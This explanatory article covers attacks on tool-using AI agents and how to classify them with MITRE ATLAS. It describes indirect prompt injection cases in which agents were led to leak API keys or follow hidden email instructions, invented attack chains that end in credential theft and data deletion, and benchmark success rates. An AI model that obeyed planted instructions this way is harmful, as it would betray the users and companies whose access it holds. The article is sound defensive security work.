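# Attacks on AI agents through their tools: credential harvesting, data poisoning, clickbait and data destruction

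## How AI agents use tools, and how an attacker gets in

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result, until the task ends. Agents act through tools, which are functions or services such as document search, a web browser, a database or a command shell (a text interface for running programs). These tools give the agent access to somebody's mail, files or accounts, and an attacker who can influence what the agent reads may be able to use that access. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from an American non-profit research organisation, gained four entries on this problem in November 2025. They cover stealing credentials through an agent's tools, poisoning the data that tools retrieve, baiting agents with web pages, and destroying data.

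Without tools, a language model only produces text. In an office example from *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), the model suggests a list of steps, and the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email. An agent takes those steps itself, which saves labour but also removes the person who might have hesitated at an odd step.

### The loop, one pass at a time

Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant to find the delivery date in a supplier's latest email and enter it in the calendar. Before the model runs, the program around it assembles the context, which is all the text and images the model receives when it chooses its next step. The context holds the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and a description of each available tool. Each description includes the tool's name, an explanation of what it does, and a schema listing the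 arguments it accepts.

The model then generates text. If the text follows the agreed format for a tool call, with the name of a tool and values for its arguments, the program treats it as a request. Here the model might name the email-search tool and give the supplier's name as the search term. Nothing happens outside the model until the program acts on the call. The program reads the call, applies whatever checks its developer wrote (perhaps a pause for the employee's approval), runs the search and appends the result to the context. The model runs again on the longer context and generates a second call, which creates the calendar entry. On the third pass it writes a short reply to the employee, and the loop ends.

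By the second pass, the context contains text from the supplier, or someone posing as the supplier, rather than from the employee. If that text changes which call the model generates next, the program will try to execute the changed call.

### Whose authority a call carries

A credential is a password, key, token or session cookie that proves identity or grants access. The program usually attaches it to a tool call just before sending the call, so the model does not need to hold it. The credential's source determines what an attacker can gain by steering the agent.

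An agent that works in the user's own browser uses the user's session. When the user logged in, the website issued a session cookie (a token that the browser sends back with each request), so the website treats the agent's clicks as the user's. MITRE notes that a session cookie can let whoever holds it bypass some multi-factor checks, because the session has already passed them.

A shared company assistant may instead run under a service account, an identity that belongs to a piece of software. Employees, and anyone else who steers the assistant, may then be able to use it to reach things that an employee's own login would not open. Many tools use an API key, a long string that a service accepts from whoever presents it. Developers often keep these keys in a configuration file on the machine where the agent runs. An agent with a tool for reading files may be able to read that file, which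 would put the key in its context.

The receiving service checks the credential, which doesn't record why the agent made the call. A request to create a calendar entry carries the same valid token whether the employee asked for it or a stranger's email prompted it.

Many of these connections now follow one standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol's parts. The host is the application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or ChatGPT. A client inside the host maintains the connection to a server, an outside program that offers tools. About a year after MCP was introduced, one directory listed more than 18,000 servers.

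Model Context Protocol (2026) published an example of a tool call with the July 2026 version of the standard. The call contains only the name of a tool ("search"), a one-word query ("otters") and some data about the client program. The specification of tools, also from Model Context Protocol (2026), classes them as "model-controlled", meaning the model can find and call them on its own. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call.

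### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Telephone networks once had a similar weakness. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes how voices and control commands used to share a channel, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. The phone system ended this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Databases have their own version, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for something like a name, and a carelessly written program runs it. Parameterised queries fix this. The programmer writes the command in advance and passes the user's input separately, so the database never interprets that input as a command.

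A language model receives instructions and data in the same input. The program joins the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results into one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. Developers label the source of each part and train models to give some parts priority, but the labels are tokens in the same sequence, and the priority is a learned tendency that can fail.

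David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), concludes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025) that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way that parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. His example is a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may follow it.

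Security researchers have called this prompt injection since 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who types malicious instructions into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in material that the agent will read, as the candidate did, and needs no access to the agent.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that once an application retrieves outside material, strangers can supply part of its prompt, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing it. They compared processing this material to running arbitrary code. Their list of delivery routes is still usable as a checklist: web pages and social media posts that a search will turn up, code repositories, emails to an assistant that processes mail, text that a user copies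 from an attacker's site, and images. They also showed that web page text invisible to the human reader could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page from the browser's sidebar.

### How far models still fail

Developers have since trained models to resist planted instructions, with uneven results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, most from 2025. Participants placed text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specific harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

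No model resisted every attack. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that reached the attacker's goal, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was highest for agents that called ordinary tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

Dziemian and colleagues treat those percentages as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn, because contestants saw the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to provoke, which real attackers seldom do. But the percentages can also understate the risk, since the count of attempts includes every exploratory try and an attacker may need just one success. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 99.5% of attempts failed, but contestants still found a working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios.

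*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, found a higher average. A separate model used as a judge classified 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, while automatic checks classified 15.4% that way. Under the judge's classification, the compromise rate was 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. Haiku's success rate on its assigned tasks also fell, from 75.0% in clean runs to 52.6% under attack. That drop is much larger than its compromise rate, so an injection can make an agent fail its task without achieving the attacker's goal.

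An attack's success also depends on the kind of injection, and a model that usually resists planted commands may still pass on planted false information. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a test of models that produce compliance documents, reports a mean attack success rate of 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 55.8% against the older GPT-4o. Attempts to override the model's instructions never worked on Sonnet 5 and worked on GPT-4o 30% of the time, but injections aimed at falsification succeeded against GPT-4o in every trial.

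### The confused deputy

Computer security has an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that an outsider leads into misusing its authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing records. Users could choose which file received the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing records.

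Each component had worked as designed, but the compiler had permissions from both the user and the company and could not specify which to use when it opened a file. Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would then have written its debugging output with the user's permission, and the attempt to write to the billing file would have failed.

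An agent is in much the same position, except that the outsider doesn't have to be a user. It acts with the authority of the user or a service account while reading text from people who lack that authority. David C argues that a conventional confused deputy can be fixed but that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so the program around it has to enforce the limits. His working assumption is that an injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

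The tool server can be a second deputy. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, points out that a shared server uses its own credentials to act for many callers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), requests in the current version of MCP are self-contained, so a server that has to remember a shopping cart can issue an identifier for the model to pass back later. The server has to check who owns the cart on every call, because having the identifier doesn't prove ownership. Without that check, one user's agent could open another user's cart.

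### Other ways in

Some attackers do not need to inject anything. A thief with a user's password or session cookie can log in and give orders that the agent will treat as its owner's. An exposed control panel (an administration page that an operator has left open to outsiders) can be worse because, depending on the product, it may let an intruder read past conversations, change the agent's instructions or connect new tools.

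An attacker can also get in through a malicious tool. The tool's description enters the model's context when the user connects it. Huang and colleagues found that five of the seven MCP clients they tested did no static validation, meaning they didn't check the text of such descriptions before it reached the model. The attack may work without the model calling the tool, because instructions in one tool's description can change how the model uses another.

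Malicious code inside a tool can cause harm even when the model behaves perfectly. MITRE gives the example of an email tool that sends the requested message but silently blind-copies the attacker. It cites a real case, a backdoored MCP server that used the name of the email service Postmark.

| Way in | What the attacker controls | Does the attack depend on misleading the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The text that a user types | Yes, where the text has to override the developer's instructions |
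| Indirect prompt injection | Material that the agent reads | Yes |
| Stolen account or session | The user's identity | No |
| Exposed control panel | The agent's settings | No |
| Malicious tool | The tool's description, code or responses | Yes for descriptions and responses, no for code |

### What the attacker does next

In credential harvesting (AML.T0098 in ATLAS), an attacker uses the agent's tools to collect passwords, keys and tokens from places such as shared documents, code repositories and chat channels. In tool-data poisoning (AML.T0099), the attacker alters data that a legitimate tool will retrieve, so that the agent takes in false information or planted instructions. In agent clickbait (AML.T0100), the attacker uses deceptive web content to get a browsing or computer-using agent to click, copy or navigate in ways its user did not intend. In destructive tool invocation (AML.T0101),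 the attacker uses the agent's tools to destroy data they are able to change or delete.

Users often combine tools from several servers in one session, so Model Context Protocol (2026) treats risk as a property of the whole session. One attack can also chain the techniques. For example, a deceptive page could lead a browsing agent to save a false note in the company's knowledge base. A second agent then retrieves the note and follows it to a document that holds a database password. Finally, the attacker has that agent use the password to delete the customer records.

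## Classifying an attack with MITRE ATLAS and other catalogues

A security team writing up that last attack would have to decide where each of the four techniques begins and ends. Agreed names let the team look up countermeasures and compare the incident with those at other companies, provided everyone uses the names the same way. This is hard because the four ATLAS entries are similar to at least six others.

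### How ATLAS is organised

ATLAS has the same basic layout as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. Its top level consists of 16 tactics, which are an attacker's objectives at different stages, such as getting in, staying in or stealing credentials. Each tactic contains techniques, which are methods for reaching that objective. Some techniques have sub-techniques, whose numbers have three extra digits.

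A technique can serve more than one tactic. MITRE lists the planting of prompts through a public-facing application (AML.T0093) under both initial access and persistence, because the planted text gives the attacker access and may then stay in the victim's system for a long time.

The catalogue also contains mitigations and case studies. The July 2026 data file has 37 mitigations, each with a list of the techniques it may counter. A case study is either an incident, in which somebody carried out the attack for real, or an exercise, in which researchers tested whether it would work. MITRE divides the attack in each case study into steps and assigns each step a technique and a tactic.

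One case study covers Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs a coding agent inside GitHub's automation. The agent reads issues and comments, which outsiders may be able to write. Microsoft's Defender researchers attacked it in a lab, and MITRE splits their exercise into eleven steps. The researchers first studied the agent's code, its tools and the events that start it. They then wrote a prompt and placed it in GitHub content, which the agent read and followed. The agent's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox that confined its shell commands, so it could return the settings of the running process, including an API key. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked that access on 5 May.

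Credential harvesting (T0098) is the ninth of those eleven steps. The first eight cover how the researchers prepared, got in and took control of the agent, and the last two cover how they could get the key out. Filing the attack under T0098 alone would omit most of the points where a defender could have stopped it.

### What a maturity level means

Every ATLAS technique has a maturity level. "Feasible" means researchers have shown the technique can work, "demonstrated" means somebody has made it work in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new maturity filter that lets users separate emerging threats from established ones.

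The level reflects the strongest evidence that MITRE has accepted for a technique. One real incident is enough to make a technique "realized", even if the product involved has since been fixed. The level doesn't measure how often a technique is used, how often it succeeds or how much damage it does, and a company can't tell from it whether its own agent is exposed.

Levels can also mislead when a technique is broad. MITRE rates tool poisoning (AML.T0110) as realized, but gives that level to only one of its three sub-techniques, malicious code hidden inside a tool. It rates malicious tool descriptions as demonstrated and malicious responses as feasible.

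A technique's maturity label also depends on how MITRE codes its case studies. Radware, a security company, sent an email with concealed instructions to a Gmail inbox connected to ChatGPT. When the user later asked for ordinary help with the inbox, ChatGPT retrieved the email and followed the instructions. An inbox that an agent reaches through a connector looks like a data source behind a tool, which tool-data poisoning (T0099) covers. But MITRE filed the email under T0093, which is labelled "demonstrated", and did not link the case to T0099, which is still labelled "feasible". It would therefore be a mistake to give poisoned data a low priority because of its label.

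### Where the four entries came from

MITRE created the four entries on 25 November 2025 and published them in the first ATLAS update of 2026. Zenity, a company that sells security products for AI agents, says its researchers helped shape all four. It also contributed to an entry on attackers who hide their commands in an AI service's traffic (AML.T0096).

The catalogue has since moved to monthly releases. Cunningham and Dotter report that Secure AI, a project MITRE set up with industry in 2024, helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies. The project also created new ways for outsiders to propose changes and helped produce the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, a format for analysing a major AI security event soon after it happens.

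MITRE draws on current events for the catalogue. For example, it investigated OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in February 2026. By July, the catalogue had an entry on publishing poisoned agent tools (AML.T0115.002), which lists OpenClaw's tool hub as one place attackers can distribute them and cites an outside report on add-ons that stole cryptocurrency.

Frequent revision of ATLAS causes problems for anyone who cites techniques by number. In the July 2026 file, the entry on using stolen session cookies gives AML.T0103 as the number for stealing them, but AML.T0103 is the entry on deploying AI agents. Cookie theft is AML.T0113. An incident report should therefore give each technique's name and number, and the ATLAS release that the team used.

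### The four entries in the July 2026 file

| Technique | Tactic | Maturity | Mitigations that MITRE links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential harvesting (AML.T0098) | Credential access | Demonstrated | Segmentation of the agent's components |
| Tool-data poisoning (AML.T0099) | Persistence | Feasible | Guardrails |
| Agent clickbait (AML.T0100) | Execution | Demonstrated | Guardrails; written guidelines for the model |
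| Destructive tool invocation (AML.T0101) | Impact | Realized | Logging; three kinds of permission limits; human approval; limits on tool calls once untrusted data is in the context |

In MITRE's definition of credential harvesting, the attacker already has some access to an agent on the victim's system. The definition doesn't specify how the attacker got that access, so a planted instruction and a stolen login both qualify. MITRE lists email and note-taking apps such as Obsidian among the places an attacker might look for credentials.

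In tool-data poisoning, the attacker may alter data in a database, a knowledge base, a search index or a third-party service, and may write the content so that common searches find it. MITRE files the technique under persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold. A poisoned record can affect every agent that retrieves it until somebody finds and removes it.

MITRE puts agent clickbait under execution, the tactic of running malicious code, because the agent may copy code from the page and run it on the user's computer. A page that only gets an agent to click an advertisement also meets the definition of clickbait, but it fits poorly under execution.

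Destructive tool invocation (T0101) covers only the destruction of data. It does not cover tampering, such as when an attacker gets an agent to quietly replace a supplier's bank details.

A missing link in the mitigation column is poor evidence that a control doesn't work, because MITRE links mitigations to techniques unevenly. It links one mitigation to credential harvesting (AML.T0098) but twelve to the general entry for misuse of an agent's tools (AML.T0053), which is a step in most of these attacks. Permission limits appear under a closely related entry on credentials in document indexes but not under credential harvesting, where they would help for the same reason. Two other mitigations, validating the inputs and outputs of an agent's components and AI red teaming, aren't linked to any of the four techniques. Someone looking for countermeasures should therefore check the entries for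 every step of the attack.

### Telling poisoned data from its neighbours

Tool-data poisoning has the least clear boundaries of the four techniques. In a summary from early 2026, Zenity described it as placing malicious or inaccurate content on a victim's system, where an agent picks it up, and said it can include prompt injection and phishing. By that description, it would cover a large share of all indirect prompt injection.

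MITRE rewrote the entry on 31 July 2026. The technique now concerns a data source that an agent's tool "treats as a source of information", and the entry explains how it relates to three related techniques. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defensive measures, still has the earlier wording, which defines the technique more broadly.

T0099 still overlaps with T0093, which covers planting prompts through a public-facing application. If the attacker got the content in through a public form, an email address or a shared folder, both entries may apply, because T0093 describes how the content entered and T0099 describes where it ended up.

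When an agent retrieves content directly from the attacker's own website, MITRE suggests drive-by compromise (AML.T0078) instead of T0099. The agent has visited a hostile page, but the attacker hasn't altered any source that the victim controls or has connected to the agent.

The distinction is clearer when the tool is malicious. If it changes what it returns, the technique is the runtime-response form of tool poisoning (AML.T0110.002), which MITRE added on the same day as the rewrite. T0099 applies only when a non-malicious tool passes on bad data unchanged.

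### Telling the credential techniques apart

ATLAS has several entries for stealing credentials from AI systems, and two are easy to confuse with T0098.

In RAG credential harvesting (AML.T0082), an attacker tries to get credentials out of a document index by questioning the model that uses it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches the index and adds matching passages to the model's context. Companies often build these indexes from internal files in bulk, and can include a file containing a password without noticing.

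The other technique, credentials from AI agent configuration (AML.T0083), covers the theft of keys that developers leave in an agent's configuration files. These are the agent's own keys, rather than passwords that employees left in a document or a chat.

The place where the attacker found the credential usually determines which entry applies. A password from a document index falls under T0082, one from the agent's configuration under T0083, and one from a mailbox or repository that the agent searched with a tool under T0098. Some cases fit two entries. Many agents search their document index by calling a tool, which fits both T0082 and T0098. In the GitHub exercise, the key belonged to the agent's own process, so T0083 would have been reasonable, but MITRE chose T0098 because the agent's file-reading tool returned the key. A team can record both entries, as long as it also notes where the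 credential was, because someone will have to clean up that location.

### Four invented cases

Suppose a software company lets customers file support tickets through a web form, and its agent reads new tickets with a ticket tool. An attacker files a ticket with instructions for the agent to search the company's documents for passwords and include them in its reply. T0093 applies because the ticket came in through a public-facing application, and T0099 applies because the ticket sits in a data source that the tool consults. If the agent obeys, the team should add indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001). If the search finds a password, the team should also add T0098. Sending the password in the reply is exfiltration through a tool call (AML.T0086).

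Which codes apply depends on how the attacker gets in. If someone had used a stolen employee login to edit an internal help article, T0099 would still apply, but T0093 would not, because no public-facing application was involved.

In another case, an attacker puts an instruction on their own website, disguised as part of a product review. A research agent opens the page and follows the instruction. That is drive-by compromise (T0078) together with indirect prompt injection. If the page also has a fake download button that an AI browser clicks, clickbait (T0100) describes that part better. T0099 would be a fair description only if the poisoned text were copied into a source that the victim controls. For example, a company's web crawler might copy the review into an internal search index, and an agent might retrieve it a month later.

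A tool server that alters its responses is the hardest case to classify from the outside. Suppose a retailer connects its agent to another company's parcel-tracking server, which returns correct delivery dates but adds a line telling the agent to forward the customer's address. If the server's operator, or an intruder on the server, made it add that line, this is tool poisoning (T0110.002). But if an outsider typed the line into a delivery note and the server returned the note unchanged, it is T0099. The agent receives the same text either way, so an investigator has to compare the stored record with the response to tell the two apart, and may need the server operator's help. A server that garbles dates because of a bug fits neither entry, since both require a deliberate act.

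Finally, an employee asks a coding agent to clear out old test data. The agent misreads a settings file and deletes the live customer database. The damage could be as bad as anything under T0101, but none of the four techniques applies, because MITRE's definitions all start from something an adversary does and no adversary was involved.

An event therefore counts as an attack rather than an accident if an adversary's act led to the tool call. That act could be a planted instruction, a stolen login, a malicious tool or an order from a dishonest employee. The agent doesn't have to malfunction. If a thief logs in with a stolen password and tells the agent to delete everything, T0101 applies, even though the agent did exactly what the logged-in user asked.

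Investigators won't always know at first whether an attacker caused a deletion. They can check the agent's context for text that an outsider could have written, and the login records for sessions that the user doesn't recognise. Until they have an answer, "deletion, cause unknown" is an accurate label. Filing every lost database under T0101 would exaggerate how often attackers destroy data this way, and could send the team looking for an intruder when the problem was an agent with too many permissions.

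### ATT&CK and OWASP

Many security teams already use ATT&CK for ordinary intrusions, and it now covers some AI-related attacks too. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes version 20, from October 2026, which adds "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" to the Enterprise part of the catalogue, bringing it to 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The release also documents an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

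An AI-assisted breach may not involve the victim's agent. The attacker might use a chatbot to write malware, or launch their own agent inside the victim's network, which ATLAS lists as AML.T0103. Credential harvesting under AML.T0098, by contrast, takes place through an agent on the victim's system. A report that says only that "AI was involved" doesn't identify whose agent it was, and the choice of ATLAS entries depends on that.

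MITRE links many ATLAS techniques to their ATT&CK counterparts. Drive-by compromise, for instance, is linked to T1189. In the July 2026 file, none of the four entries has such a link. A team whose reporting software accepts only ATT&CK codes could record the conventional steps, such as a stolen login, but would have no code for the agent's part in the attack and would need to add the ATLAS number by hand.

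The Top 10 for large language model applications from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks risks in an application, whereas ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do. The tenth item in the 2025 edition is "Unbounded Consumption", which MITRE cites in its advice on limiting an agent's tool calls and spending. An attacker could run up such costs on purpose, or an agent stuck in a loop could do so by accident. A list of risks can cover both, so it is more useful than ATLAS to a developer reviewing a design, who doesn't yet know what would cause a failure. ATLAS is better for reconstructing an attack because it breaks the event into steps.

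### Do vendors and overlaps undermine the catalogue?

Companies that sell security products help to write ATLAS, which gives them a possible conflict of interest. In an article describing its contributions to ATLAS, Zenity writes that buyers increasingly ask whether a product maps its detections to the catalogue, and calls this a "procurement signal". A vendor that gets a new technique into ATLAS may therefore add to what its customers look for in a product.

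Vendors also have a reason to present an old problem as a new one. Zenity goes too far when it describes agent clickbait as a class of attack that traditional security models don't contain. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that text on a web page could steer Bing Chat, and ATT&CK has long had an entry for websites that compromise their visitors. The new element in clickbait is an agent that can act on what it sees, for example by pressing buttons and running code, and that is a good reason for a separate entry.

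Vendors' influence doesn't make the entries wrong, however. Security companies see attacks that others don't, and they have staff with the time to study them. Other kinds of organisations contribute too. The 16 that Cunningham and Dotter thank for their part in Secure AI include several banks, a hospital company and Siemens, as well as security firms such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet. MITRE also revises published entries, as it did with T0099 in July.

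How cases get into the catalogue is a more serious concern. The last ten case studies in the July 2026 file are all exercises, most of them by security companies or Microsoft's security researchers. Researchers tend to test well-known products and publish the attacks that succeed. A catalogue built from such reports is good evidence that an attack is possible, but weak evidence of how often it happens or fails.

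Overlap between entries causes more trouble when a team counts techniques than when it describes an incident, because a case study can list as many techniques as the attack involved. The invented support ticket would count towards as many as five techniques. Zenity suggests that companies gauge their maturity partly by the share of relevant ATLAS techniques that they have mapped to monitoring controls. One control on document searches could count towards both T0082 and T0098, while a gap that no entry describes well would not affect the share. Teams that need statistics would do better to count each incident once, by the harm it caused, and keep the full list of techniques for the written account.

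## Mapping what an agent can read, reach and change

ATLAS describes attacks on agents in general. To judge which of them could work against a particular agent, a team has to know what the agent's tools read, which systems and secrets they reach, and what they can change. The team can record this in an inventory with one row per tool, then join the rows into attack paths, which are routes from content an outsider can write to an action that causes harm.

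### Taking the inventory

The team starts by listing every tool the agent can call when it runs, including any that came with the application. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, points out that searching tickets, changing records and sending messages outside the company carry different risks, even when one familiar service offers all three. A connector to such a service therefore needs several rows. For each row, the team answers six questions in order:

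1. Who can write what the tool reads? This includes people who write to it indirectly, such as a customer whose attachment ends up in a search index.
2. Whose authority does the tool use? It could be the user's session, a service account, or a key that several agents share.
3. Which secrets can the tool reach with that authority, whether or not the agent's task requires them?
4. What can it send out, and to whom?
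5. What is the largest change its credential permits? This may be far more than the developer had in mind.
6. Can somebody undo that change, and how long would it take?

The fourth question is easy to get wrong because many tools that seem only to read can also send data. A browser fetches a web page by sending an address to a server, and that address can contain stolen data. *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026), an archive of notes by the software developer Simon Willison, has several examples. The search tool in Notion's agent accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so it could pass data to an outsider's site. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user without approval, and when the user opened such an email, images in it could leak data.

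Reading also matters for the sixth question, since nobody can reliably take back a leaked secret. In OpenAI's example, an agent drafts replies to customers and a person approves each one. The person controls what the replies disclose, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and may have another way to disclose them. Users tend to worry more about what an agent can change than about what it can read. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 69.2% of survey respondents said they were less likely to let an agent delete files. People who grant permissions one at a time may therefore grant read access too readily.

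### A support agent with six tools

Suppose a software company has an agent that answers support tickets. Its inventory might look like this:

| Tool | Who can write what it reads | Authority | Secrets in reach | What it can send out | What it can change, and the way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket reader | Any customer | Service account | Other customers' details | Nothing | Nothing |
| Document search | Staff, and customers whose attachments the company indexes | Service account | Passwords in old internal guides | Nothing | Nothing |
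| Repository reader | Staff, and outsiders who report bugs or propose code | Token for all the company's repositories | Keys left in code | Nothing | Nothing |
| Browser | Anyone with a website | An employee's browser profile, still logged in to several sites | Whatever those sites show the employee | Anything that fits in a web address or form | Whatever those sites allow; the way back depends on the site |
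| Email sender | It reads nothing | Support mailbox | None | Any text, to any address | Nobody can recall a sent message |
| Database writer | It reads nothing | Service account with permission to edit and delete | None | Text in fields that customers can see | Any customer record; last night's backup is the only way back |

Four tools read content that outsiders can influence: the ticket reader, the document search, the repository reader and the browser. Three can cause harm: the browser, the email sender and the database writer. Pairing each tool in the first group with each in the second gives 4 × 3 = 12 possible attack paths. For example, a ticket could contain an instruction to email another customer's details to a stranger. The browser is in both groups, so one web page could lead the agent to submit a form on another.

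If the company removes the browser, it loses a source and an action together. That leaves 3 × 2 = 6 pairs.

Halving the pairs doesn't halve the risk, because a ticket can still lead the agent to delete every customer record, which may be the worst outcome on the map. If the company instead kept the browser and limited the database writer to adding notes to the open ticket, the count would stay at 12, but the agent could no longer delete those records. The count also depends on how the team divides the tools. Listing "reply to customer" and "send new email" separately adds four pairs but gives the agent no new ability.

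Pairs also leave out the middle of a path. In a theft, an attacker's ticket might direct the agent to fetch a key with the repository reader and then send it out with the email sender. The repository reader can't send anything, but it makes this theft far more serious because its token gives access to all the company's code. Writing out the whole path also helps a team spot limits that won't work. For example, allowing emails only to the person who filed the ticket wouldn't stop this theft, because that person is the attacker.

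A better way to rank paths is by what OpenAI calls the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. For the support agent, that might be losing a day's customer records or disclosing a working key. The team would then consider how easily an outsider can write to the source, since anyone can file a ticket but few people can edit an internal guide.

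### Two shortcuts

A full map takes time, but one rule of thumb offers a quicker check. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against combining three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use the untrusted content to make it fetch private data and send it out. A single tool can provide all three capabilities. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that anyone can file, access private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private data.

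Willison's remedy is to remove at least one part of the trifecta, and he usually finds the ability to send data out the easiest to remove. This protects against theft but not destruction. Suppose the support company removes the agent's browser and email sender, and hides the database fields from customers. The trifecta is gone because the agent can't send data out, but a ticket can still lead it to delete the records. Willison acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that the trifecta covers only data theft.

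Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the idea. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state (alter something outside itself) or communicate externally.

Meta advises that, until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these in a session. If it needs all three, it should work only under supervision, such as by a person who approves its actions.

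Meta's main example is an email assistant with all three properties. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders (removing A), keep it away from real data (removing B), or have a person check each message to an unfamiliar recipient (restricting C). The support agent also has all three, but it has to read strangers' messages and use customer data to answer them. The realistic choice is to restrict C by requiring a person to approve outgoing mail and changes to the database.

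The two rules cover the four ATLAS techniques unevenly:

| Technique | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Credential harvesting | Catches theft by sending secrets out; misses an agent that uses a stolen password itself | Catches both |
| Tool-data poisoning | Catches planted instructions that lead to data theft; misses false information | Also catches planted instructions that lead to changes in sensitive systems; misses false information |
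| Agent clickbait | Catches a browsing agent with access to private data | Also catches one with access to sensitive systems; permits one with neither |
| Destructive tool invocation | Misses it unless the agent also has all three capabilities | Catches it where the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data |

The weakness of the Rule of Two is that it allows an agent to have A and C without B. A browsing agent with no private data could still run harmful code from a web page or post spam under the company's name. The diagram published with the rule originally marked this combination as "safe". In a correction to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that the combination can still cause harm, and that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to limiting permissions, and says it doesn't protect against excessive privileges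 or misinformation in an agent's answers.

The rule applies to one session at a time, so an attack can be spread over two. For example, a browsing agent might save a false note that a second agent later follows. The first agent may have no private data and the second may read only company documents, so each session has just two of the properties, but together they have all the properties the attack needs. Meta suggests filtering an internal agent's data by author, which would stop this attack only if the company's records show that the note came from outside material.

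Human approval is another uncertain limit. Meta warns that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and Willison's archive cites a study published by Anthropic in August 2026 that supports the concern. Partway through a session, each of 1,053 paid testers was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing for its automatic alternative. Even so, a team should keep paths that require approval on its map and mark them as guarded.

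### What expert scores add

A published threat model can help a team find threats it has overlooked. Huang and colleagues, who tested seven MCP clients, listed 57 threats to MCP systems. They divided an MCP system into five parts: the host and client, the language model, the tool server, the data stores and the server that issues access tokens. They then sorted the threats using STRIDE, a Microsoft scheme whose six categories are spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Most of the threats fell under tampering or information disclosure.

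They ranked the threats with DREAD, also from Microsoft, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability from 0 to 10 and adds the ratings. Prompt injection scored the full 50 points. Command injection, in which an attacker's input reaches a system command, scored 47.5, tool poisoning 46.5, remote code execution 45 and the confused deputy problem 42. Overbroad permissions scored only 21.

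The researchers assigned these scores, drawing on a list of 25 vulnerabilities from the security company Adversa AI, and they acknowledge that the scoring is subjective. Some results are hard to defend. Tool poisoning received 46.5, but "advanced" tool poisoning received only 21.5. Exposed configuration files, which can contain API keys, received zero for damage, although a single key may give access to everything in an account. Adding the ratings together also hides contradictions. "Excessive agency" received zero for reproducibility, which means it is difficult or impossible to repeat, yet its total of 22.5 puts it above overbroad permissions.

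The low score for overbroad permissions shows why a team can't take its priorities from a general list. Permissions determine how much harm a prompt injection can do, even though they aren't an attack themselves. Prompt injection scored 10 for damage because it could destroy a system or its data, which is plausible for the support agent but not for an agent whose only tool searches a public website. A team can use the list to check the map for gaps, but it has to judge the severity of each path from the inventory.

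### How maps go wrong

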